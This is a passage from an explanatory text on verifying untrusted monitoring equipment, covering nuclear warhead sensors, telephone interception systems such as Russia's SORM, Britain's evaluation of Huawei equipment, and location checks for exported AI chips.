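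Late disclosure would catch a cheating operator, but only after the information had leaked. If the secret is a missile's location and the host can move the missile, the damage may be temporary. A warhead's design stays sensitive for decades, so late disclosure is a poor way to protect it.

### Joint equipment and random selection

*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* describes a 1988 Sandia design that produces data every party can read and no party can forge alone. Each party contributes its own authentication unit, and the data pass through all of them, so each party needs to trust only its own unit. The operator can therefore no longer invent a violation and blame the host.

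After nearly two decades of work, Simmons described this as a complete technical solution. But he assumed that a suitable sensor existed and that the parties would cheat only by manipulating its data. If the operator's unit uses the DSA and picks its own random number $k$ for each signature, it can still hide a message in the signature, so the host would want to combine the chain with a joint choice of $k$.

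The host also needs evidence that the sensor in the ground matches the agreed design. It can ask the operator for 20 identical sensors, install one at random, and take the other 19 apart. If the operator has rigged only one, there is a 5% chance that the host will install it and a 95% chance that the host will take it apart. To be certain that a rigged sensor is installed, the operator has to rig all 20, and the host would then take apart 19 rigged sensors.

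The host then has 19 chances to find the alteration. If each examination had a one-in-ten chance of finding it, independently of the others, the host would have about an 86% chance of finding it at least once. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a change too small for the host's microscope will be invisible in every sensor. Random selection works well against an operator that hides something in a few devices, but badly if the host doesn't know how to find what was hidden. It also doesn't check what happens to the sensor after it is installed.

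### Information barriers

Some measurements are too sensitive for the operator to see. If inspectors could record all the radiation from a nuclear warhead, they might learn how to build one. An *information barrier* processes the measurement inside a closed system and shows only an agreed result, such as yes or no.

The United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which doesn't, began building a treaty sensor together in 2007. It measures gamma rays from plutonium to check whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold. A high ratio indicates plutonium suitable for weapons. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) explains that the device reports pass or fail and keeps the exact ratio hidden.

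A yes or no answer contains at most one bit, but in the silo example, inspectors who could move the threshold after every answer could narrow the ratio to about a thousandth of its possible range in ten measurements. The host therefore has to make sure that nobody can change the threshold.

The partners designed the device together from standard commercial components. They wrote two versions of its software, one in the programming language Ada and one in assembly code, to find out which would be easier to authenticate. In 2012 they tested it at Dounreay in Scotland on plutonium samples of a few hundred grams, then changed the analysis to improve its accuracy. In 2014 they tested it again on internationally recognised reference samples.

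The device worked in the laboratory, but the partners still call it a research tool. They were unsure how inspectors should interpret a result when they don't know the object's true ratio. For example, if the device wrongly failed 2% of genuine warheads, inspectors who tested 100 should expect about two failures from an honest host. They could repeat the test, but they could not look at the radiation data to find out what had gone wrong.

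An exercise in December 2010 revealed problems that lay outside the device itself. Britain played a nuclear-armed host at a site of its Atomic Weapons Establishment, and Norwegian inspectors visited a mock storage building to plan how they would use seals and a radiation detector. The host withheld the building's plans and would not discuss how the warhead containers were made. It also described the building ambiguously, and the inspectors misunderstood its purpose.

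The inspectors could not tell how somebody might remove nuclear material unseen, whether their seals would work on the containers, or whether the host could fake the detector's reading. Fire and explosives rules shortened their time inside and made it harder to talk to each other. They left without a suitable inspection strategy. A perfect information barrier would not have helped much, because inspectors who don't know what is in the walls or the container have little reason to believe it when it reports a "yes".

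Norway and the United Kingdom recommend that the parties agree on procedures and vocabulary long before a visit, and that inspectors come several times. They also suggest that hosts ask why each fact is classified. For instance, a host could tell inspectors about some of a building's physical security and then change it to compensate, but nobody can make a warhead design harmless after it is disclosed.

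At a 2011 workshop in London, delegates from 13 other countries discussed a further difficulty, the *initialization problem*. Inspectors need to know that an object really is a warhead when it first enters the monitoring system. A lump of plutonium with the right ratio would pass the British-Norwegian test even if it had never been part of a weapon.

### Testing a device without opening it

Recent research has tried to reduce the need to look inside equipment. One method is *fuzz testing*, which means feeding a device many slightly different inputs and watching how it responds. In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used it to detect representative attempts to tamper with a radiation detector's data.

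Li, Vavrek and Peisert (2026), in *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, extended the method to compare a detector in the field with a "golden copy", a second detector that nobody could have tampered with. They tried it on three detectors and caught the tampering even when the two units came from different manufacturers. But detectors that had not been tampered with also differed in complicated ways, so a simple alarm threshold may not be enough.

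Fuzz testing can find only behaviour that the tests provoke. If a chip misbehaved only after receiving one particular 40-bit pattern, a million random inputs would have about a one-in-a-million chance of including it. Fuzz testing is therefore better at finding crude tampering with the measurements than at finding a backdoor triggered by a secret command.

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a system that uses an analogue circuit in place of some of the digital chips. The researchers send neutrons through an object and time their arrival at a detector. Different isotopes absorb neutrons of different speeds, so the full pattern of arrival times would reveal a good deal about the material. A digital system records the whole pattern, then hides most of it using chips that nobody can fully inspect. The analogue circuit measures only chosen parts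 of the pattern. It distinguished a fake made of depleted uranium from an item of highly enriched uranium with high confidence.

This method compares each object with a reference item, so inspectors still have to be sure that the reference is genuine. The hardware problem also extends beyond warheads. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), which looks for lessons for treaties on AI chips, urges governments to develop secure and affordable ways of verifying hardware before they need them.

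Another approach lets the host make the cryptographic records itself. In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), a state gives its treaty partner a *commitment* for each warhead, a short code computed from the warhead's record. The state can mix a random number into the record first so that the partner can't work out the record by guessing. The partner can't read the record from the code, but if the state later discloses the record and the random number, the partner can check that they match the code. Each new commitment links to the last, so the state can't change a warhead's history unnoticed. The system combines an American and a Russian family of codes, so neither country has to rely on the other's standard alone.

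A host that builds the system itself has less reason to fear that the operator has planted a hidden channel. However, the host's commitment to its records proves only that it has not changed them since, so inspectors still have to visit sites to check whether the records were true. If a host committed to records for 1,000 silos and lied about ten, visiting 20 silos at random would have about an 18% chance of exposing a lie. Visiting 260 would raise the chance to about 95%, but if 100 of the silos held declared missiles, those 260 visits would also reveal the positions of about 26 of the missiles, at least until the host moved them.

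## Interception equipment inside telephone networks

The host in this case is a telephone company, and the operator is a police force or intelligence agency. The host has little say over the interception equipment, whereas treaty partners can negotiate over the design of a sensor. The law obliges the company to install the equipment, often at its own expense, and a government can take away its licence if it refuses. Vodafone's *Law Enforcement Disclosure report* (2014) describes these pressures in the 29 countries where the mobile phone group had received demands for help over the previous year.

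### Warrants and direct access

In most of those countries, Vodafone itself controlled the interception. An agency obtained a warrant and sent it to a small team of Vodafone employees, most of whom had a high security clearance. If the team found the warrant in order, Vodafone's equipment copied the target's calls and passed them to the agency. Where the law allowed, Vodafone followed a European technical standard that keeps the agency out of the rest of the network. A similar American law, the 1994 statute known as CALEA, requires telephone companies to build in the ability to intercept calls, but a company employee has to take part in switching on an interception.

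With *direct access*, the agency has a permanent link into the network and enters the target's telephone number itself. The company doesn't receive a warrant and cannot see whose calls the agency is intercepting.

Suppose the courts approve 100 interceptions in a year and the police want to carry out 103. If the telephone company has to switch on each one, it can refuse the three that come without a warrant. If it carries them out anyway, an inspector can still find them by comparing the company's records with the court's. If the police have direct access to the network, the company has no records to compare with the court's 100 orders, and only the police know about the other three.

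Even under the first design, the company knows little about the demands it handles. Vodafone's staff processed them "blind", without being told why the agency wanted the information. They could reject a demand with faulty paperwork, the usual reason for a refusal, but had little chance of spotting a warrant that the police had obtained with false evidence. The German staff who could read the NSA's selectors at Bad Aibling were in much the same position. In Vodafone's example, a single warrant against five people with several accounts and devices each could also produce more than 100 separate instances of access.

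Vodafone wrote that direct access was compulsory in "a small number of countries" but did not name them, because it feared reprisals against its staff. According to IHRB's *Vodafone's Transparency Report*, the Guardian put the number at about six, which would be about a fifth of the countries covered. This is weak evidence of how common direct access is worldwide, since Vodafone did not run networks in Russia or China. Company statistics are also a poor guide, because a company in a direct-access country receives no demands for interception and could truthfully report zero while the state listened to thousands of calls. IAPP's *Vodafone reveals govts have direct access to all phone conversations* reports that Vodafone's chief privacy officer, Stephen Deadman, called for governments to disconnect all direct-access links.

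### Russia's SORM system

The best-documented example of direct access is SORM, the system that Russian telephone companies must install for the Federal Security Service (FSB) and the police. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) describes the technical rules for mobile networks.

The company buys the interception equipment and installs it on its own premises, where it connects to a remote terminal run by the security services. The company gives the terminal a password with full access, and the terminal then changes the password, which locks the company out of the controls. When an officer enters a subscriber's number, interception has to begin within thirty seconds. The officer can choose "total interception", which includes what people say, or "statistical monitoring", which covers only details such as the number called, the time and the caller's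 location. The company also has to keep records of its subscribers and their connections for three years, and the agencies can search these remotely at any time.

The rules prohibit the equipment from logging whom the agencies intercept or what it sends them.

Russian law required a court order for interception, except in the first 48 hours of an urgent case, but the companies had no right to see the court order. Under a ministry order of 2000, the agencies did not have to inform the companies of interceptions or show them the court's decision. A citizen challenged this provision of the order, the Supreme Court ruled it unlawful, and the ministry repealed it. When a campaign group asked in 2006 what had changed, the ministry replied that the repeal did not mean anyone had to inform the companies.

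Supervisors were not much better informed. In 2007 the same group asked the Prosecutor General's Office to check whether the ministry's interception orders complied with the law. An official called the group back to ask for copies of the technical attachments, because the office could not get them from the ministry.

### Roman Zakharov v. Russia

Roman Zakharov edited an aviation magazine in St Petersburg and chaired the local branch of a press freedom organisation. In 2003 he sued three mobile phone companies to make them remove the SORM equipment. The Russian courts dismissed his case because he could not prove that anyone had intercepted his calls. They also refused to admit two court orders he had found that authorised interceptions after they had started. One of them, from October 2002, covered calls made between April and October 2001, which is difficult to reconcile with a 48-hour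 limit.

The European Court of Human Rights let him challenge the law without proving that he had been a target, and in December 2015 it ruled unanimously that Russia had violated the right to privacy. It considered direct access "particularly prone to abuse" because the agencies could intercept anyone's communications without showing a court order to the company "or to anyone else", and because the equipment kept no log, so supervisors could not discover interceptions that no court had approved.

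The court orders were weak protection. Notes by Russian district courts showed that the agencies often sent no evidence with their requests and that judges never asked for any. Some judges approved intercepting every telephone call in the area where a crime had taken place. Showing such an order to the telephone company would not have helped, since the company would have had to obey it.

The judges therefore looked for safeguards at every stage:

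- An independent authority, preferably a judge, checks that there is a reasonable suspicion and that interception is necessary. Its authorisation names a person or a set of premises.
- The agency shows the authorisation to the telephone company before it gets access.
- The agency keeps records of its interceptions.
- Supervisors are independent of the agency, can read its secret files, and are themselves open to public scrutiny.
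- The authorities tell the target afterwards, once this is safe, or let anyone who suspects interception complain without proof.

The court weighs these together and does not insist on every one. It had accepted British law even though it did not require the authorities to notify targets, because anyone in Britain could complain to a special tribunal. Russia fell short on nearly all of these points. Zakharov received €40,000 for his legal costs and no damages.

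Later rulings kept to this approach. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the same court accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but required independent authorisation at the outset and supervision throughout. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the FSB had ordered the messaging service Telegram to help decrypt users' messages. The court repeated its criticism of direct access, this time for internet communications, and held that Russia could not require a service to weaken encryption for all its users. The ruling had little practical force, because Russia had left the European human rights convention in September 2022 and had passed a law against carrying out the court's new judgments.

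### Why governments keep targets secret from company staff

In 2008, members of Moscow's city council discussed requiring the agencies to show telephone companies a court order when requesting information about subscribers. Representatives of the FSB and the Interior Ministry replied that orders authorising interception were classified, and the proposal failed.

The concern is reasonable, because an employee who sees a list of targets might recognise a friend, take a bribe from a gang, or work for a foreign intelligence service. A single warning to a target can ruin an investigation. Vodafone says secrecy also protects innocent people, because the police often collect information about a suspect's relatives and contacts.

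These are good reasons to limit how many employees know, but they don't justify direct access. Vodafone's cleared employees were forbidden to discuss a demand even with their own managers, so a state can use the warrant design and still keep its targets secret from nearly everyone in the company. A state that doesn't trust even those employees could have the equipment encrypt its log so that only an independent inspector could read it. The need to keep targets secret from the company is therefore a weak reason for SORM's ban on logging, which also prevents the country's own supervisors from seeing what the agencies do.

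### The closed room at AT&T

Mark Klein, a technician at the US telephone company AT&T, discovered what looked like direct access, although US law provided for the other design. In 2003, AT&T transferred him to a building on Folsom Street in San Francisco, where he looked after the equipment that connected its network to the rest of the internet. *The Whistleblower Who Uncovered the NSA’s ‘Big Brother Machine’*, an account in The MIT Press Reader by Cindy Cohn, one of the lawyers he went to, describes what he found.

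The internet cables met on the seventh floor but also ran down to the sixth, where AT&T had a locked room, 641A, that only workers cleared by the NSA could enter. Klein did not have clearance, but he knew the colleague who did. A cabinet next to the room held splitters, which divide the light in a fibre-optic cable. They sent one copy of the traffic on to its destination and the other into the room.

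Although Klein worked for the host, next door to the equipment, he did not know what the NSA searched for or kept. The splitter copied everything, so he had good evidence only of what went into the room. A court later held that he could "only speculate" about what happened inside, according to Wikipedia's *Room 641A*.

In December 2005, newspapers reported that President George W. Bush had allowed the NSA to eavesdrop without warrants, with help from telephone companies. Customers responded with dozens of lawsuits, including *Hepting v. AT&T*, which relied on Klein's evidence. Congress stopped these suits in July 2008 with section 802 of an amended surveillance law, which gave the companies retroactive immunity. Judges had to dismiss a case if the Attorney General certified, with enough supporting evidence, that the company met one of several conditions, such as having acted on a court order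 or an official directive.

The Attorney General, Michael Mukasey, certified that AT&T met one of the conditions, according to Willamette Law Online (2011), but he did not say publicly which one. One of the conditions was that the company had given no help, so the dismissal did not establish whether AT&T had done what Klein described. The customers argued that the immunity was unconstitutional, but the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the law in *Hepting v. AT&T Corp* (2011), an appeal that combined 33 of the suits. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2012.

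Congress had deliberately left people free to sue the government. Cohn's organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, had begun such a case in 2008. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jewel v. National Security Agency* records that a judge dismissed it in 2010 because the customers had not shown that the surveillance affected them personally, and that the appeal court revived it on the same day that it upheld the companies' immunity. The case eventually failed because the evidence the customers needed was a state secret, which left them without compensation from either the government or the companies. The Supreme Court refused to hear it in 2022.

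There is a fair argument for immunity. A company accused of helping the NSA illegally may have a written assurance that the request was lawful, but secrecy rules can stop it from showing that assurance to a court. Suing the agency that made the request seems more just. But immunity also removes one of the company's main reasons to refuse an illegal request, and customers can't refuse for themselves because they don't know about the request. AT&T could not have counted on immunity, since it faced more than two years of litigation before Congress changed the law.

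### Intruders who used the interception system

Intruders can exploit the equipment that lets the police listen to any call. In 2004 and 2005, intruders secretly installed software in the exchanges of Vodafone's Greek subsidiary and used the manufacturer's built-in interception functions. They listened to more than 100 mobile phones, including those of the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, and several ministers. Vodafone Greece was not using the separate management system that would normally control and record interceptions, which made the intrusion easier to hide.

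Vodafone found the intruders' software in March 2005 after a network fault and quickly removed it, which made it much harder for investigators to trace the intruders. The investigators came to suspect American intelligence but did not prove it in court. The Greek privacy regulator fined Vodafone €76 million, although others had done the spying.

The intrusions disclosed in 2024 were much larger. American officials attribute them to a Chinese state-backed group known as Salt Typhoon, while China denies involvement. In November 2024 the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA said the hackers had broken into several telephone companies and stolen customers' call records. The hackers had also obtained the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information that was subject to court-ordered police requests. The White House soon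 counted at least nine American companies among the victims. By August 2025 the FBI reported 200 affected American organisations and activity in 80 countries.

Newspapers reported that the hackers had reached the systems that companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. The agencies' statement is consistent with these reports but doesn't include how far into those systems the hackers got. Even a list of targets would be valuable, because China could learn which of its own agents the FBI was watching. For governments, this risk is a better reason to keep such lists from telephone companies than the risk of dishonest employees.

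Direct access would not have solved the problem, though. It needs the same interception functions and adds a permanent link that an intruder could also use. In a network built to SORM's rules, the company would have no log to check and could not tell a foreign spy's interceptions from the FSB's.

In January 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that CALEA already required telephone companies to secure their networks against intruders. In November, under a new chairman, it withdrew that ruling and said it would rely largely on the companies' promises to improve.

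## Huawei's security evaluation centre in Britain

Telephone companies also have to trust the firms that make their equipment. Several British networks bought theirs from the Chinese company Huawei, and the British government worried that China might use it to spy on calls or shut down a network. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where staff with British security clearance searched its products for flaws. Huawei owned and funded the centre, as The Register (2015) points out, so it was the host and paid the people who inspected its products.

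According to TechCentral.ie's *No evidence Huawei is spying on UK*, this arrangement raised doubts about the transparency of the centre's work, and in 2014 the government added an oversight board. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, chaired the board, later through its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Huawei supplied the deputy chair, and other members came from ministries and network operators.

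### What Huawei could not see or direct

Huawei's headquarters gave up several powers that employers usually have. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) sets out terms of reference under which GCHQ led the appointment of senior staff and the NCSC alone decided which products mattered to national security. The NCSC also approved the centre's yearly programme. A letter of authority from Huawei let the centre's managing director handle money, hiring and purchasing.

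Staff needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services. Recruits worked under escort until they had it, typically for six months. Three failed the vetting in 2017 and had to leave.

From 2012 the centre sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time, so headquarters could not edit them first. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, the centre could withhold the full details from Huawei while operators protected their networks. It did so in 2019, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). GCHQ also directed the centre's research into tools and techniques. This research lay outside the board's remit, so Huawei's executives on the board had no formal say in how the centre looked for flaws.

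The centre could require Huawei to deliver hardware within 12 weeks and source code within 30 days. In 2019, Huawei was late with 5 of 30 hardware requests and 3 of 27 software requests. One late software delivery held up a review, and Huawei supplied the material only after staff took the matter to the managing director.

Huawei kept some influence over the centre. It agreed the annual budget, and its executives could argue their case on the board, which worked by consensus unless GCHQ used its right to make the final decision. But the board unanimously agreed its reports from 2018 to 2021, so Huawei's executives accepted harsh criticism of their company.

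### How the evaluators worked

The centre had about 40 staff. Together with the NCSC and the network operators, they ranked Huawei's products by risk and aimed to examine each relevant one at least every two years. They studied either one product alone, in a *product evaluation*, or an operator's whole deployment, in a *solution evaluation* that used a copy of the operator's network they had built in Banbury. The products contained far too much code to read line by line, so the staff wrote programs to scan it.

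In 2018 the centre's staff compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station, the equipment that connects mobile phones to the network. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) reports that the older version contained 70 full copies and 304 partial copies of OpenSSL, a free and widely used encryption library. Whenever somebody discovers a flaw in OpenSSL, a manufacturer has to correct every copy, which is hard if nobody knows where all the copies are. Huawei had cut the numbers to 6 and 17 in the newer version, but that version still appeared to contain ten publicly known flaws, some of them from 2006.

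The evaluators also looked for programming functions that copy data without checking that it will fit. An attacker can exploit these to overwrite other parts of memory. Huawei's own rules prohibited these functions, but they made up about 11% of the direct calls to memory-copying functions on a circuit board that handled outside traffic. Some of the code redefined a safe function so that it ran the unsafe one instead, which a reviewer searching for unsafe names could easily have missed. The oversight board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice rather than correcting it.

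### Matching the reviewed code to the code in use

Programmers write *source code*, and a program called a compiler turns it into a *binary*, the form that a machine runs. A dishonest manufacturer could give evaluators clean source code and ship a binary made from different code. To rule this out, the centre needed to build each product from the source code and compare the result with the binary used in British networks. The board called this check *binary equivalence*.

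The centre first tried it in 2011 and failed, because Huawei's staff in China had been sending only the source code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and delivered it during 2017. Every new package contained more code than the one it replaced, so the centre had been reviewing incomplete products for most of its first seven years.

Access to the full source code did not solve the problem, because Huawei could not reliably produce the same binary twice. Its build machines contained leftovers from earlier jobs. Some of its compilers produced different output from the same source code, and components with the same version number had different contents.

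Suppose the centre's binary differs from Huawei's in 50,000 places. Compiler settings might explain nearly all of them, but a backdoor might need only a few hundred. The evaluators cannot rule out a backdoor unless they can account for every difference.

By mid-2018, after a great deal of work, one of the four products in a pilot could be rebuilt reliably. No operator could install that version, because it depended on other software versions that British networks did not have. The centre had matched eight builds by the 2020 report, and Huawei promised to extend this to all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020. But the matching was still a special project for Britain. The NCSC wanted it to be a normal result of Huawei's engineering and doubted that Huawei would keep it up.

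A match proves that the centre has examined the right code, not that the code is secure. It also applies to only one version. In 2019, four British operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station software, and the centre had to analyse each version.

### The board's findings, year by year

In its first report, the HCSEC Oversight Board judged that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". It repeated this conclusion in its *2016 Annual Report* (2016) and its third report, *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017). In 2018 it found only "limited assurance".

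| Report | Year of testing | Product evaluations | Solution evaluations | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2017 | 27 | 3 | Only limited assurance |
| 2019 | 2018 | 39 | 3 | No material progress by Huawei; several hundred flaws and other issues |
| 2020 | 2019 | 42 | 4 | Limited progress; significantly more flaws than in 2018 |
| 2021 | 2020 | 24 | 5 | Known flaws fixed, but no overall improvement in quality |

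The board gave two main reasons for the change in 2018. The centre could not match source code to binaries, and Huawei relied on an old operating system whose supplier would soon stop supporting it. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced only 17% of the affected circuit boards by the end of 2019. They dealt with another 35% in 2020, while 23% reached the end of their supported life, leaving 25% outstanding.

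The centre had received the full source code only in 2017, and its staff were getting better at finding flaws, so the lower rating did not mean that British networks had become more dangerous. The NCSC gave the same explanation for much of the rise in 2019 and also blamed some especially badly written components. The favourable reports now look less reliable than the critical ones because they were based on incomplete code.

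In its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report*, Huawei promised to take the board's concerns seriously and pointed to a plan to improve its software engineering, with an initial budget of $2 billion. The board was unimpressed because Huawei had not specified how it would spend the money and had made similar commitments since 2012.

Huawei's rotating chairman, Guo Ping, also claimed that the report confirmed there were no backdoors in the company's equipment (Huawei (2019)). The evidence did not support this claim. The NCSC had attributed the defects to poor engineering and said it did not believe Chinese state interference had caused them. But it had also said that nobody could be confident the centre had reviewed the code running in British networks. The centre therefore could not rule out a backdoor, even if it had found none.

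### The independence audits

Every year the board hired the accountancy firm Ernst & Young to check whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre. The British government paid for the audit, and the auditors held the same high security clearance as the centre's staff. They examined budgets, hiring, purchasing, the choice of products to test, Huawei's cooperation and the release of reports.

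The audits did not cover the quality of the technical work, which the NCSC reviewed separately. They also did not cover physical access to the building or electronic access to its computers, so they could not have discovered whether Huawei was secretly reading the evaluators' files. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015) had described the centre as meeting the government's standards for a secure facility, and government security teams approved its new building in 2018.

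The auditors never found a serious breach of independence, but they did find some lapses:

- In the audit of 2017, they saw no evidence that Huawei had restricted the centre's spending. Poor records made it hard to tell whether the centre had kept to its budget.
- In 2019, three reports reached Huawei before the NCSC or the operators received them. All concerned low-impact flaws, and the centre changed its software to prevent a repeat.
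- In 2020, Huawei was late with six of nine hardware requests. The managing director's letter of authority also expired on 20 December, and Huawei was slow to renew it.

More worryingly, the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that an unspecified "contractual matter", connected with uncertainty about a new telecoms security bill, had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. The board insisted that no contract should do this. If Huawei could influence the choice of products, it could steer the evaluators away from its worst ones, and honest testing would be much less valuable.

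The centre's output is better evidence than the audits are that Huawei's money did not distort its findings. Its staff reported hundreds of flaws in their employer's products, which brought Huawei terrible publicity. But Huawei could ignore the centre's findings. In 2016 the centre described many of the faults in Huawei's build process, and Huawei rejected the findings. Two years later the centre found the same faults across the company's product lines.

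### Why access was not enough

In January 2020 the government decided that operators could use Huawei in their 5G networks, but only outside the most sensitive parts and only up to 35%. The centre's continued work was one of the conditions. On 14 July the government reversed the decision. It banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and gave them until the end of 2027 to remove what they already had.

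The United States had changed its sanctions in between. Its Entity List had restricted what American firms could sell to Huawei since May 2019, and in May 2020 it extended the controls to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology. Huawei would have to redesign its products around parts from other suppliers, and the NCSC feared that neither it nor the centre could provide enough assurance about some of the redesigned products.

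Testing could not remove this uncertainty because the centre could not examine a chip that Huawei had not yet chosen. The centre had begun to analyse some modified products in late 2019 and expected the hardware to require more effort and skill. If each evaluation had taken twice as long, the 42 product evaluations of 2019 would have fallen to 21 a year, too few to examine every product every two years.

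The sanctions also affected the centre directly, because it was part of Huawei's British subsidiary and so was on the Entity List too. It had trouble obtaining testing tools. Huawei's ownership had therefore damaged the centre's work, though through American law rather than pressure from headquarters. In November 2020 Huawei transferred the centre to a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Ltd, which was not on the list although Huawei still indirectly owned it.

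Huawei said the ban was about American trade policy, not security. The British government said American sanctions had made it impossible to guarantee the security of future Huawei equipment. These explanations are compatible, because a trade measure can create a security problem. Huawei's known defects were much the same in January and July, so they do not explain the reversal. But the American government and a group of Conservative members of parliament had been pressing for a ban anyway, so it is hard to know how much the technical argument influenced the decision. The oversight board had no part in it.

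Even without sanctions, the centre could not have determined where Huawei's loyalty lay. Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the country's intelligence agencies, and IT World Canada notes that the board did not address allegations that this exposed Huawei to government pressure. A company could be honest throughout an evaluation, receive a secret order a year later and carry it out through a software update. The centre could examine the update only if it received the right code in time.

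### The removal programme

Parliament passed the Telecommunications (Security) Act in 2021, and in October 2022 the government used it to make the removal of Huawei equipment legally binding on 35 operators. They had until the end of 2023 to remove it from the core, the central part of a network that routes calls and data. The deadline for removing it from 5G altogether is still the end of 2027, so operators may still be legally using some Huawei 5G equipment in late 2026.

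Because of the ban, the NCSC expected in the 2021 report that operators would submit far fewer new products, but it still considered the centre essential to managing the risks of the Huawei equipment in British networks. Huawei agreed to keep the centre running on the existing model for 2021. It had paid for the centre so that it could sell equipment in Britain, and it had much less reason to pay once operators could no longer buy its 5G products.

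## Monitoring devices in AI chips

The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, but chips are hard to track after a customer abroad has bought them. Smugglers usually import them legally into a third country such as Malaysia, relabel them and ship them on to China, as the researcher Erich Grunewald explained in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Smugglers can also deceive inspectors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an American indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the smugglers showed inspectors non-working replica servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

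Some researchers and politicians want AI chips to report their location, because a replica could not answer an electronic challenge that requires a secret key inside the real chip. A more ambitious proposal would have chips prove how their owners use them, so that states could check compliance with an international agreement on AI. In both cases the host is the owner of the chips, and the operator is the chip maker or a government.

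### Checking location by signal delay

Many advanced AI chips already contain a unique secret key, which they use to sign attestations of the software they run. The same key can support a location check:

1. A *landmark server* at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the round trip took.

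No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the round trip takes time $t$ and the signal travels at speed $v$, the distance $d$ satisfies

$$d \le \frac{vt}{2}$$

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 km in a vacuum. If a landmark in Singapore gets an answer from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 km away by fibre, or 750 km by any means. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the chip isn't there. An answer that takes 30 milliseconds proves very little, because the fibre limit is then 3,000 km and the chip could be in Shenzhen, or in Malaysia on a slow connection.

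The measured time also includes the chip's signing time, so 2 milliseconds of signing would add 200 km to the limit. With several landmarks, the operator can narrow the chip's location to the area within every limit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that accuracy matters most near a border. Hanoi, for example, is roughly 130 km from China, so a landmark in the city would need an answer within about 1.3 milliseconds to rule out the chip being across the border.

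A smuggler can add delay to hide where a chip is, but this only makes the chip look further away. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a fast private cable could also make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This works if the operator assumes the slower speeds of ordinary internet traffic. At an assumed 100 km per millisecond, a round trip of 26 milliseconds suggests a distance of 1,300 km, but a chip further away in Shenzhen could answer that quickly over a direct fibre. An operator can avoid this mistake by using the physical limit on signal speed. Someone could still deceive the operator by taking over a landmark server, or by extracting a chip's key and putting it in another device near the landmark.

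Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' new software would cost under $1 million and the landmarks between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. They think a working system could be ready in about a year, whereas *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated two to four years. The main weakness is that a chip can't respond to a location check while it is packed in a crate, and most smuggling happens in transit, according to Transformer. The check would therefore miss the theft as it happened, but with a register of exported chips, the operator could later ask why a chip never came online.

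Instead of installing anything in the host's machines, the US government could pick a chip from the register and require its owner to deliver it to an American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. This would reveal nothing about how the owner uses its chips, but the owner would have to trust the embassy not to alter the chip before returning it.

### The accusation against Nvidia's H20

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, over alleged backdoors in its H20. Nvidia had designed this weaker chip for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. A *backdoor* is a hidden way to get into a device or control it. Nvidia denied that its chips had any, and the regulator did not publish evidence of one.

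China had some reason to worry about what American chips might do in future. A bill before the US Congress already called for location tracking, and that same month the White House proposed using "new and existing location verification features" on AI chips. A Chinese official could read "existing" as an admission that the chips already had such features. But a chip's ability to sign a random number does not give Nvidia access to it. The owner's servers have to run software that contacts the landmarks, and an owner that refuses to install it reveals nothing through this method.

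It is harder to show that no backdoor exists. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites reports that each Nvidia AI chip contains 10 to 40 small processors. Some of them run a management system with access to everything in the chip. Chips with a feature called secure boot accept only low-level software that the manufacturer has signed. Petrie and Aarne think a manufacturer could use an update to make existing chips stop working unless they received regular permission. This is evidence that Nvidia might be able to do this, but not that it has. Chinese buyers are in much the same position as the British evaluators of Huawei's equipment, who found no backdoor but could not rule one out.

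### The American bills

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a version in the House of Representatives. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026.

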